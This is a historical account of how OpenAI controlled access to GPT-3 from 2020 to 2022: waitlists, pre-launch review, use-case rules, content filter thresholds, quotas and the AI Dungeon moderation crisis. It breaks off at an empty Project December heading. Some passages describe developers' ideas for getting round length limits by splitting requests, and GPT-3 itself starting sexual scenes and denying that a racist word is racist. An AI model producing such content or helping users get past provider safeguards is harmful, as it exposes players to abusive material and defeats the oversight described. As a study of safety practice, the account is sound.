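# How OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3, and the beginnings of its Trust and Safety team

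## The June 2020 launch and the decision to limit access

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a person gives it. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, described the model in a research paper in May 2020 and opened it to outside developers on 11 June 2020, as its first commercial product. Developers had to join a waitlist for an account, and they came to need OpenAI's approval for any product they wanted to release to the public. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021) and stopped requiring product approval about a year later. The employees who ran these checks were the beginnings of OpenAI's Trust and Safety team.

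GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. A user could turn the new model to a fresh task by typing a few examples. *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous* (Hern, 2020) describes a user who lists six companies and gives the stock ticker and founding date for two of them, after which the model fills in the other four. *GPT-3 demos*, a July 2020 piece in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, describes using GPT-2 to invent podcast episodes, which took about half an hour of extra training for each show. With GPT-3, pasting in about thirty real episodes was enough. The same ease made the model hard to police, because someone using it to write podcast titles could switch to spam a minute later without retraining the model.

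OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API. A developer's program sends text over the internet to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send text back. The developer never holds the model itself. A company that publishes a model, by contrast, puts the files online for anyone to download, and once people have copies the company has no way to get them back. A company that serves a model can close an account, and that customer's next request fails. (Text the customer has already generated is of course still out there.)

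OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released smaller versions first, found "no strong evidence" of misuse, and published the full model nearly nine months after the announcement. By then, according to KDnuggets' *Exploring GPT-3* (2020), others had already replicated it. Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and others said it hurt researchers who could not afford to rebuild the model.

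A staged release like this gives a developer time to look for problems, but the developer's control ends with the last stage. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, had said of GPT-2 that "you have to prod it to see what it can do", and that outsiders would be better than OpenAI at thinking up malicious uses. With an API, OpenAI could let outsiders test the model and still restrict or withdraw access later.

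### What OpenAI launched, and why it kept the model

The June launch was a private beta, a test version open only to people the company picked, and was free for the first two months. VentureBeat reported that day that only "qualified customers" would get access, and named the organisations that had already tried the service: the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, Reddit, Koko, MessageBird, Sapling, Replika and the legal technology firm Casetext, along with researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Reddit was looking at whether the system could help with content moderation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Another early tester was Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that makes up its story in response to what the player types.

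Anyone else could apply by filling in a form. Flowrite, an email-writing software start-up, applied that autumn and reproduced the main question, which asked for a brief description of how the applicant might want to use the API and, where applicable, "any initial thoughts you have around potential benefits or risks". Applicants who did not yet know what they would build could describe their current product instead. The form was a weak screen for dangerous uses because it relied on applicants' own accounts of what they meant to do.

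In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing the models:

- Commercial income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and so expensive to run that, if OpenAI simply published them, hardly anyone except larger companies would benefit. A hosted service could reach smaller businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It could not predict what people would do with the models, so it felt "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish something it could not take back.

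The claim about cost was fair. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* pointed out that earlier language models could run on one machine with a single graphics processor, but GPT-3 could not. VentureBeat cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and cost more than $12 million to train. Cost was a reason to offer a hosted service, but OpenAI could have done that and published the model too. Only the other two reasons were arguments against publishing. If GPT-3 had been published, anyone with enough hardware could have run it, including competitors selling access at a lower price and propagandists using it unmonitored.

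Concern about revenue alone, or about misuse alone, would have led a company to keep the model on its own servers in June 2020, so the choice is poor evidence of which motive mattered more to OpenAI. The company was open about having both. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that selling software would also teach OpenAI how useful its technology was, and borrowed a line from Walt Disney: "we make money to make more movies". Limits on who could buy access are somewhat better evidence of concern about misuse, because a company loses revenue when it turns away willing customers, though OpenAI lost little while the beta was free.

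In a later account of its safety practice, OpenAI listed "starting with a small user base" among its strategies for reducing risk and gave GPT-3's private beta as an example. Some caution about such retrospectives is reasonable, since Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI, accused it of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch. But the later account of the GPT-3 beta matches what OpenAI wrote at the time. Hern's article of 12 June 2020 quotes the company saying that it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology and was therefore starting with a private beta.

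### The waitlist and the academic programme

At launch, about a dozen companies and a few researchers had access. OpenAI began admitting people from the waitlist in mid-July and sent out invitations over several weeks, during which the first wave of public demonstrations appeared. MIT Technology Review described OpenAI as "drip-feeding the software to selected people" in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020).

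Demand was far larger than that. On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and wrote that the API had "received tens of thousands of applications to date". The technology site ZDNet had reported the same figure in late August. The current version of the launch post, however, attributes "tens of thousands of applicants" to the academic programme alone. Both statements could be true, but the figure for the API as a whole is better supported.

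How long people waited is hard to establish. Flowrite got access five days after applying, but its founders had also emailed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and several of his colleagues, after seeing tweets suggesting that this sped things up. They also sent a photograph of themselves with a flipchart on which they had drawn their appreciation. One firm's experience doesn't show how long the typical wait was, but it suggests that applicants could move up the list by showing enthusiasm and contacting staff directly.

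The waitlist slowed people down more than it shut them out. By March 2021, with the list still in force, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API and more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The share of applicants who had been given access is unknown, since people presumably kept applying. Checking products was more manageable than checking people, because a small staff could examine a few hundred apps closely but could not know much about tens of thousands of developers.

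Researchers could apply through a separate academic access programme, which already existed at launch. By September OpenAI was admitting "a very limited number" of them and had some results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It gave priority to applications on fairness and representation, such as studies of whether a model writes differently about different groups of people. OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that its models produced biased text, and outside help with the problem would be useful. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* also lists fairness and representation among the priorities of the later Researcher Access Program, alongside alignment, which means getting a model's objectives to match what people want.

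### When OpenAI announced mandatory review

In the launch post on its website, dated 11 June 2020, OpenAI describes a "mandatory production review process" that every application must pass before going live. That description may not have been in the original post, because OpenAI updated the page on 18 September 2020, according to a line at its foot. A blog reposted the full text of an earlier version on 31 July, and that copy has the same body but quite different questions and answers underneath.

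| Subject | Copy of 31 July 2020 | Version of 18 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection against misuse | Ending access for harmful uses; a beta limited to users OpenAI had "individually vetted" | Approval of both customers and use cases; mandatory review before launch; ending access |
| Grounds for ending access | Uses that cause physical or mental harm, such as harassment, deception or spam | The same kinds of harm, including intended harm; also applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their own users |
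| Open-ended applications | No mention | A key factor in approval, with a list of constraints that make an application safer |
| Usage guidelines | In development | Complete |
| Academic programme | A bare mention | Named partners and a priority for fairness research |

The July copy very probably has the same text as the June version. VentureBeat's report of 11 June quotes several sentences from the answer on bias, and they match the July copy, including the line "we're developing usage guidelines with users". By September, that line had changed to "We've developed usage guidelines".

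In June, OpenAI promised to choose its first users carefully and to cut off users who caused harm. It named harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) as grounds for termination, and Brockman told Vanian that the company would not sell the service for uses that broke its ethics code. OpenAI also said it was building tools to help developers control what the model returned. In the July copy, OpenAI (2020) did not mention any check on a finished product before launch.

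By 18 September OpenAI had that check in place. It thought the check was most needed for open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text on any topic, and which it considered "especially susceptible to misuse". It listed ways to restrict them, including keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output, capping its length and limiting the application to one topic. On 29 September Fortune (2020) printed a statement in which OpenAI repeated the review requirement and some of the questions its reviewers asked, and added that users had to sign stricter terms of service than usual.

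OpenAI therefore added the mention of the review to its launch post between 31 July and 18 September 2020. It may have been checking applications, or telling developers in the beta that it would, before it revised the page.

Public criticism came between the launch and the revision. On 18 July Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, tweeted that GPT-3 was "surprising and creative but it's also unsafe due to harmful biases". He had entered the words "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" into Thoughts, a web application that wrote a tweet about any single word. He posted the results and called for more progress on responsible AI "before putting NLG [natural language generation] models in production". AIhub later included the results among examples of GPT-3 producing offensive text. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the application under discrimination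 and toxicity. Also in July, Dynamically Typed included the Thoughts developer's tweet generator in a collection of the coolest GPT-3 demonstrations.

Thoughts exposed a gap in the June arrangements. OpenAI had vetted the developer, but not the people typing words into his website, who had no accounts. Closing the developer's account would have stopped the application, but only after the offensive tweets were in circulation. A review before launch addresses this problem, as does the September rule against applications that do too little to limit misuse by their own users.

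It is unclear whether Pesenti's complaint caused the change. Later in July, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI was using the beta as a safeguard and applying toxicity filters to GPT-3, and that it would share more details about the filters in the coming weeks. The company was therefore already answering questions about offensive output, so the timing is consistent with a link. But OpenAI gave no reason on the page for the September revision, and it had other possible reasons. It had watched developers use the API for three months, it planned to start charging for access before the end of the year, and paying customers would want to release products to the public. The criticism probably added some pressure, but OpenAI might well have written launch rules that autumn anyway.

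## How an application was approved, 2020 to 2021

Developers who came off the waitlist could experiment with GPT-3 fairly freely, but they needed OpenAI's approval once an application went live. According to *Going live*, part of Tingiris's handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Packt, 2021), an application was live if it served the model's output to more than five people, including the developer's colleagues. If a developer launched without approval, OpenAI could revoke their API key (the code that identifies a customer's requests) without warning. It could also block the account permanently.

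Developers asked on OpenAI's forum what this rule covered. Cents asked whether a program that only formatted documents needed approval, and someone else asked about products that used GPT-3 only to search text. OpenAI's staff replied that anything reaching more than five people needed a review, including search products, internal tools and tests with outside users. Another developer planned to have GPT-3 guess which musician a comment was about, then look the name up in a separate database and discard the model's answer. That also needed a review, because a live app was still using the output.

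The rule was easy to apply, since a developer can count users more easily than judge risks, but it also put a lot of harmless software in the review queue. Each new feature of an approved product needed its own review, according to a developer's guide, *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*.

### What the reviewers wanted to know

In the September 2020 revision of its launch post, OpenAI listed five questions that its reviewers asked:

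- Did OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended was the application?
- How risky was it?
- What did the developer plan to do about misuse?
- Who would be using it?

Open-endedness worried OpenAI so much because a developer could put an empty text box on a website and forward whatever visitors typed to GPT-3. Each visitor would then have roughly the same powers as the developer, without OpenAI ever having vetted them. The developer's guide lists apps that reproduced the API, or the Playground (OpenAI's own web page for trying out the model), for people without a key among the products OpenAI barred.

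Open-endedness also affects how much a reviewer can learn about the other questions. If an application only turns a few bullet points into a polite email, a reviewer can try a dozen inputs and get a fair idea of how it will handle others. If users can type any request, a dozen harmless results are weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI therefore encouraged developers to narrow what their products could do, and also suggested restricting who could use them and monitoring them after launch.

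### The pre-launch form

Developers applied through an online form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. The surviving copy on OpenAI's form page is undated and has a notice at the top that a simpler form has replaced it. Tingiris described a form of the same name in August 2021 that also required a video and a LinkedIn profile, so the surviving copy is probably close to what developers filled in that year, though individual questions may have changed.

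Applicants confirmed that they had read OpenAI's use-case guidelines, described the product in at most five lines and picked its main use from a list. They then submitted a video of up to two minutes for each feature. Each video had to show the application handling several inputs, at least one of them "irrelevant or inappropriate".

The video was a sensible thing to ask for, because a developer could easily write that an application rejected abusive requests but had to build something that worked before filming it. However, the developer also chose the inappropriate input, and could presumably pick one that the application handled well. In March 2021, OpenAI wrote that it also "red teamed" applications, attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses.

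The second half of the form covered security. OpenAI asked for the longest input a user could enter and the longest output the application could return. Applicants did not count any instructions that their software added to the user's text before sending it to GPT-3. They could include a few sample prompts, especially if they wanted more than the default length. OpenAI also asked who the users were, what the terms of any free trial were, and what safeguards the developer had put in place. Its examples included filtering content, having a person check the output and telling users that an AI had written the text.

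OpenAI said it would reply "typically within 2 business days" with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. That was enough time to watch a video and think about a design, but not to audit a company's software, which OpenAI does not seem to have attempted. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked how much technical detail to include. Rosie Campbell, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on how developers experienced its safety processes, answered that a high-level summary should be fine.

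Campbell also confirmed that the review was mainly about safety, and that OpenAI was not judging how original or compelling an idea was. According to Tingiris, the review was also meant to help OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing power a growing application would need.

### The use-case guidelines

In its use-case guidelines, OpenAI sorted applications into those it would almost always approve, those it would decide case by case and those it disallowed. Reviewers considered every application individually, so even one in the first category could be rejected.

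The sample project in Tingiris's handbook is a low-risk app that answers questions using only a file of answers the developer has written. Its scope is so limited that it would be hard to get propaganda or medical advice from it. Tingiris concluded from the guidelines that the app was "almost-always approvable".

OpenAI judged summarisers case by case. According to a guideline that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarisers that accepted a paragraph of at most 150 tokens (about 110 words, or less than a minute of speech) and used its content filter to exclude unsafe text. It generally did not approve summarisers that accepted any content a user wished to submit. In *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, a developer who wanted to summarise business meetings and university lectures realised that the rule excluded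 the whole product, and asked whether adding a classifier to confirm that the text was a lecture would help.

The first developer asked whether the 150-token limit applied to everything a user submitted or to each request sent to GPT-3, and came away from the discussion thinking that OpenAI might approve a product that split 600 tokens into four requests. If so, the limit would not have achieved much. But OpenAI's form asked about the length of the user's input, which suggests that the limit applied to everything the user submitted. Another developer, in jkane's thread, noticed that a user might get around the limit by uploading a long document and then using the API's question-answering feature to get a summary of it.

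OpenAI's rules for social media were blunter. On 26 February 2021, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2023), OpenAI clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet / Instagram generators". This ban would have covered Thoughts, which generated tweets from a single word and drew Jerome Pesenti's complaint in July 2020. According to the developer's guide, OpenAI also barred software that posted generated text to social media without a person checking it, as well as apps for political output and for medical or legal advice.

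Chatbots were harder to classify. According to the guidelines, as a developer quoted them in *Safety guidance*, OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they had "extremely strong controls" on topics and responses. It set a very high bar for general friendship bots and did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual ones.

OpenAI also disallowed applications that misled users into believing a human had written the responses. Harish asked in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* whether a product could refer simply to "AI". An OpenAI employee replied that developers did not have to name GPT-3 or OpenAI, but users needed to know that a human had not written the text.

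The guidelines also led some developers to abandon products before submitting them for review. In *What are you building with GPT-3?* (2021), a discussion on the entrepreneurs' forum Indie Hackers, a developer described a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish. People who saw the prototype were impressed. When the tool was about 80% finished, the developer read the safety guidelines closely and found that its output was about four times the permitted length. Shortening the descriptions made them useless. The team tried to rework the idea, then gave up, partly because it disliked depending so heavily on OpenAI.

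A product description seems no more dangerous than an answer from Tingiris's app. But the question-answering app drew on text its developer had already written, while the Polish tool composed new marketing copy, and OpenAI treated long generated text as a risk in itself. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains why. Earlier influence operations, or covert campaigns to sway public opinion, had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped output length to make GPT-3 less useful for that work. (It later found that the caps had little effect on violations.)

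The caps had exceptions. The Polish tool's developer understood that established products could ask for longer outputs if they gave OpenAI more detailed usage data. This account is second-hand, but it fits with OpenAI's mention of a pilot in which a small number of customers generated long text.

### The content filter, quotas and rate limits

By March 2021, OpenAI's models were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of them would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI therefore had to rely on software to check the text, and on limits that made abuse slower and easier to spot.

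The content filter sorted text into three classes: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive and 2 for unsafe. In *How does the content filter work?*, Giada asked whether it used a blacklist or sentiment analysis. An OpenAI employee said only that it used these classes and erred on the side of caution. *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, code that robgon-art posted in July 2021, shows in more detail how the filter worked. A developer's program sent it the text followed by the word "Label:", and the filter, itself a language model, continued with a digit.

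The filter also returned a log probability, the natural logarithm of its confidence in that digit. OpenAI's sample code used a threshold of −0.355, or about 70% confidence. If the filter returned a 2 with more confidence than that, the code treated the text as unsafe. If it was less confident, the code treated the 2 as a probable false alarm and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more likely, or kept the 2 if neither was available. The code also treated any output other than 0, 1 or 2 as unsafe.

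In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, Osho described running the filter on a list of animals that included bees, ducks and elephants. The filter returned a 2 with 70.16% confidence (a log probability of −0.35437), just above the 70.12% threshold, so the list counted as unsafe. An OpenAI employee told Osho that the text was "good to go", and another user pointed out that the employee had reversed the rule. A developer who followed the employee's first answer would have published the text that the filter rated unsafe with the most confidence and held back the doubtful cases.

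The exchange also shows that the filter depended on developers, who ran it as a separate step in their own software and had to interpret the result and decide what to do with it. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look at a product's safeguards before launch.

Quotas limited how much a customer could use in a month. OpenAI described token quotas as a way to "keep a pulse on usage", and it billed only for actual use, so a large quota cost nothing by itself. For example, a developer with a quota of $100 a month could buy about 1.67 million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, at the form's price of roughly $60 per million. If each request used 300 tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply, that would allow about 5,500 requests a month. A hundred users could then make about 55 requests each, or a little under two a day.

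A popular product would quickly reach a quota that size, and its developer would have to ask OpenAI for more. The quota would do less to stop a spammer, because at 50 tokens a request, the same $100 pays for more than 30,000 short messages.

To curb spam and misleading content, OpenAI's reviewers expected developers to limit how often each user could make requests. These rate limits also protected developers, who had to pay if someone's script sent requests to their application all night. One developer in the *Safety guidance* thread worried that rate limits would rule out a chatbot called Raven, which made at least a dozen requests for every message. Another had asked OpenAI about this on Slack, and reported that using several requests to produce one better answer might not rule an application out.

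### What developers objected to

Many developers wanted to know more about how OpenAI applied its rules. In jkane's thread they asked it to publish examples of approved and refused requests. One complained that it was unclear whether a grey area meant "likely to be approved" or "highly unlikely" without an exceptional defence. Campbell replied that OpenAI wanted to help people get approved, and that when it refused a request it tried to give feedback so that the developer could change the product. This helped people who had already built something, but was less useful to those still deciding what to build, as the Polish team had been when it needed the information.

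Others objected that the rules changed. A developer in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* wrote that new restrictions had ruled out their application halfway through development, and called the changes arbitrary. The thread is undated, so the complaint is hard to match to a particular revision, but OpenAI revised the guidelines several times in this period. Two weeks after the entry on tweet generators, it added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses, and in August 2021 it updated the document to cover code generation.

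The same developer asked what risk certain chatbot topics posed. Someone replied by quoting OpenAI's documentation, which listed dangers such as false medical information, prejudice, incitement to violence and encouraging self-harm, and explained that OpenAI limited chatbots to a clear business or user purpose to reduce them. The developer answered that the rules ignored context, arguing that a game character would not mislead anyone about anything that mattered and that any violence by the character would be part of the game.

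The developer was right that some of these risks are smaller in a game. Few people would ask a game character whether to call an ambulance. But a character's messages can still distress a player, and GPT-3 could easily produce text that didn't fit the character. Another participant had built a general-knowledge chatbot without the content filter and asked it whether using a particular racist word was racist. The chatbot answered no, and gave the same answer when the participant rephrased the question.

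The complaint about romantic chatbots was stronger. The developer suspected that OpenAI banned them to avoid bad publicity, and nothing on the quoted list of risks clearly explains a total ban.

OpenAI's staff could also describe the rules more strictly than the written guidelines did. An employee told Raven's developer that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". Other developers pointed out that the written guidelines set a very high bar for such bots but did not ban them. A later reply in the thread again described a high bar. The difference may have been small in practice, since OpenAI wanted developers to constrain chatbots that could discuss anything.

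The best-known dispute concerned Jason Rohrer, a game designer who used GPT-3 to make a friendly chatbot called Samantha. Rohrer let other people customise it through a service called Project December, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to either dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool, and OpenAI ended his access. On 1 September 2021 Rohrer posted OpenAI's email on Twitter, calling it Samantha's "death sentence".

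Rohrer objected to monitoring on privacy grounds. Futurism reported that he called talking to a chatbot "the most private conversation you can have" and accused OpenAI of taking a "hyper-moral stance". He conceded that some users had probably made their chatbots sexually explicit, but he did not want to get involved. OpenAI's rules, however, made developers responsible for limiting misuse by their users. Rohrer's point about privacy was reasonable, but he was asking OpenAI to trust an open-ended companion bot that nobody monitored.

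Some developers suspected that OpenAI was more lenient with its larger customers. In *How to get 600 characters limit like in copy.ai*, one complained that Copy.ai, a marketing-text service, accepted inputs of 600 characters and appeared not to filter sensitive text. The input length is weak evidence of favoritism, because 600 characters is only about 150 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Copy.ai's own instructions would have made the full prompt longer, but OpenAI told applicants not to count those. The complaint about filtering was stronger. Copy.ai replied that it was revising its trust and safety policies and actively discussing with OpenAI how it handled toxic content.

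Some developers also faced delays. In *Haven't received an email regarding the result*, a developer who had waited longer than the promised two days wondered whether silence meant rejection. The reply said that OpenAI answered every request, whatever the result, and that the email might be in the spam folder. Waiting for a larger quota could be worse, because the product was already running. Developers in the thread *URGENT*, which probably dates from 2022, described requesting an increase and hearing nothing. One asked how long such requests were taking and warned that a long cut-off could be fatal to a new business.

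## The safety staff and the misuse they found, 2021 to 2022

The developers who complained about slow or unclear answers were dealing with a very small staff. Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage its product safety work. At the time, the applied team, which turned the company's models into products, had about 30 of OpenAI's roughly 180 people. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adler described the job as working out which uses OpenAI was comfortable with, writing policies to match, finding who broke them and deciding what to do about it.

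Within about a week of Adler's arrival, his manager, Mira Murati, told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The group included two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors, and more people followed over the next two or three months. From what Adler heard second-hand, they thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, partly because it lacked the technical means to control what customers did, though they did not object to selling AI in principle.

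Adler's early findings lend that view some support. When he started, OpenAI had rules about kinds of application but no content policy governing the text itself. Its content filter was "really, really inaccurate", though it was the best the company had. One of his first projects was to adjust the filter's confidence thresholds, which improved the results without requiring a new filter. This was useful because engineers' time was scarce.

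Rosie Campbell, who answered developers' questions on the forum, joined OpenAI in 2021, when it had around 200 employees. In Knowledge Distillation's *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, she said she had worked on API safety, user policies, and the systems for monitoring and responding to incidents. She remembered doing so many different things that she "constantly felt underwater". In *Speaker Bio*, she also described leading a team of safety specialists, the staff who reviewed applications. The heavy workload may explain some of the delays and inconsistent answers.

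OpenAI came to call this work Trust and Safety, the usual name at internet companies for writing and enforcing rules on what users may do, though it is unclear when it adopted the name. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Platform Abuse*, a job advertisement posted on 20 October of an unstated year, describes a "small, focused team" inside the Applied AI group. The analyst would look for new kinds of abuse and take turns being on call outside working hours. The newest product the advertisement mentions is Copilot, a code-writing tool from summer 2021, and it omits DALL-E 2, an image generator released in April 2022. OpenAI therefore probably wrote the text between those dates, though it may have reused old wording in a later advertisement.

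Dave Willner became OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023). He had written Facebook's first systematic content policies and later ran community policy at Airbnb. According to Stanford's *Dave Willner*, he left Airbnb in 2021 and worked for OpenAI as a consultant before becoming the first person to hold the role. When Willner took over, Adler had been at the company for more than a year.

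OpenAI described the team's mission in *Operations Program Manager, Trust & Safety*, a job advertisement it wrote after launching ChatGPT in November 2022. The team was to "define acceptable uses of OpenAI's technology", set up systems to detect and respond to unsafe uses, and increase the number of uses that OpenAI could safely permit.

Outside contractors also did some of the work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described meeting workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a content moderation filter. Training such a filter requires people to read and label examples, including the worst of the text.

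### AI Dungeon

The best-documented misuse of this period happened in AI Dungeon, Latitude's text adventure game. Latitude launched it in December 2019 using GPT-2 and had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. Latitude added GPT-3 in July 2020. The game was very open-ended because players could type any action they liked.

OpenAI nevertheless exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most customers to use, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). A developer with a modest tool for writing product descriptions faced much tighter limits. OpenAI probably made the exception because the filters would have ruined the game, since Latitude later complained that they blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude was also one of OpenAI's first customers and featured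 in its marketing.

Within days of the game's 2019 launch, Nick Walton, one of Latitude's founders, acknowledged on Reddit that some players had sent him stories that made them very uncomfortable. In the game's early months, players posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that blocked certain words, but some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model turned to euphemism.

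OpenAI said that in April 2021 its recently introduced monitoring showed that some players' inputs were leading AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman told Wired that content moderation decisions "are difficult in some cases, but not this one". The game had been using GPT-3 for about nine months by April, and OpenAI could have learned of the problem much earlier by reading what players wrote about the game.

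Enforcing the ban was harder. Latitude switched on a filter on 26 April without telling players, who began seeing an error message in some of their stories. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle triggered the filter after a swear word. The filter also blocked the same player's scene of a mother hugging her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of stories that the filter should have caught but missed.

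Players were angrier still about privacy. Latitude's staff would read stories the filter flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories, including private ones. Some players had used the game to write about sexual fantasies they hid from everyone else. One said the game had helped them deal with having been sexually abused as a child, and compared the new policy to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom. Walton told Vice that staff looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the rules. But the filter also flagged innocent stories, such as ones that mentioned old laptops, so staff would read some of those too.

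The revolt hurt Latitude. According to Utah Business, the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, and moderators of an unofficial chat server closed it for a while so they could sleep. Players also began to leave for NovelAI, a planned rival whose server gained more than 6,000 members in a few days. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, a freely available model that OpenAI did not control.

Their departure was a problem for OpenAI's whole approach, because OpenAI could cut off a customer but could not stop that customer's users from going elsewhere. Adler said in his podcast interview that when OpenAI decided whether to allow a use without some safeguard, it considered whether another AI developer already did. He worried that companies reasoning this way would keep undercutting one another on safeguards.

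### How common was the sexual content?

The commonly cited figure that 31% of adventures in the game were sexually explicit comes from a player called AetherDevSecOps. On 18 April, the player found a security flaw that exposed every private story. They downloaded several hundred thousand of the stories and reported the flaw to Latitude. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reproduces the player's report.

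The sample covered adventures that players had created from 15 to 18 April. AetherDevSecOps discarded the text written by the AI, the opening scenarios, multiplayer games, copied adventures and any adventures beyond a user's fifth. This left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million typed actions. An adventure counted as explicit if any action in it contained a word used only in a sexual sense. 59,100 adventures, or 31.4%, met this test. Adding words with both innocent and indecent meanings raised the share to 46.3%.

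AetherDevSecOps called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. That is right for the number of adventures with any sexual content. But a single word in a long story was enough to count, so the share of play that was mainly sexual could have been much lower. The analysis also did not measure how many stories involved children, the content OpenAI had demanded that Latitude stop. The figures mostly help explain the revolt, since close to half of the stories contained something a player might not want Latitude's staff to read.

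### Who was responsible

Latitude's account differs from OpenAI's. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that sexualised children, and raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to ban such material, and told Latitude to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's. Latitude rushed to build its own because "the risk of getting shut down was real".

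Both companies could be right about how they found out. Latitude describes stories that players had published, while OpenAI's monitoring could also have picked up private ones. Latitude's claim that OpenAI changed its policy fits Adler's recollection that there had been no content policy a few months earlier. However, Latitude wrote its account later, when it wanted to win players back, and Wired reported at the time that Latitude was making changes after a warning from OpenAI. OpenAI probably set the deadline, whichever company raised the matter first.

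Latitude also says that OpenAI required it to have people moderate stories, which it stopped doing in August 2021, and that the filter automatically banned some players by mistake, including some who had not written the offending text. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller collection of text, and players discovered unsafe material in that collection. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data and still produced forbidden scenes.

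This part of Latitude's account is well supported. In an October 2025 opinion article for The New York Times, which also appeared in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler wrote that he was leading product safety in spring 2021 when he "discovered a crisis involving erotic content". He said that users started some of the sexual scenes and the AI started others. Banning players was a poor remedy for the latter. In its March 2022 review of what it had learned about misuse, OpenAI did not mention AI Dungeon, but admitted that it had filtered toxic training data less aggressively because it first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research project.

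OpenAI's efforts to detect this material then caused a further breach of privacy. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a contractor at Taskup, a company that OpenAI's data-labelling supplier was using. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI get better at identifying sexual content involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that OpenAI stopped sending samples to the supplier after the leak.

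Latitude was slow to tell players about the leak. It blames its lawyers' advice and also OpenAI, which at the time had to approve all of Latitude's communications and took longer than Latitude wanted. The leak was separate from the security flaw that AetherDevSecOps had found in April, although many players treated them as one incident. Players' privacy fears had turned out to be reasonable, since the stranger who leaked their stories had been reading them without their knowledge or Latitude's.

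Adler wrote that OpenAI debated user freedom for months before prohibiting erotic uses of its models in November 2021. He said the company was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. It thought volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and it lacked the tools to manage this safely.

This would explain why OpenAI refused to approve any romantic chatbots, which had puzzled developers. Adler's account calls for some caution, because he was writing to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, and attachment to chatbots had become a much more prominent issue by 2025. But OpenAI had already raised a similar concern in 2021, in its dispute with Jason Rohrer.

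### Project December

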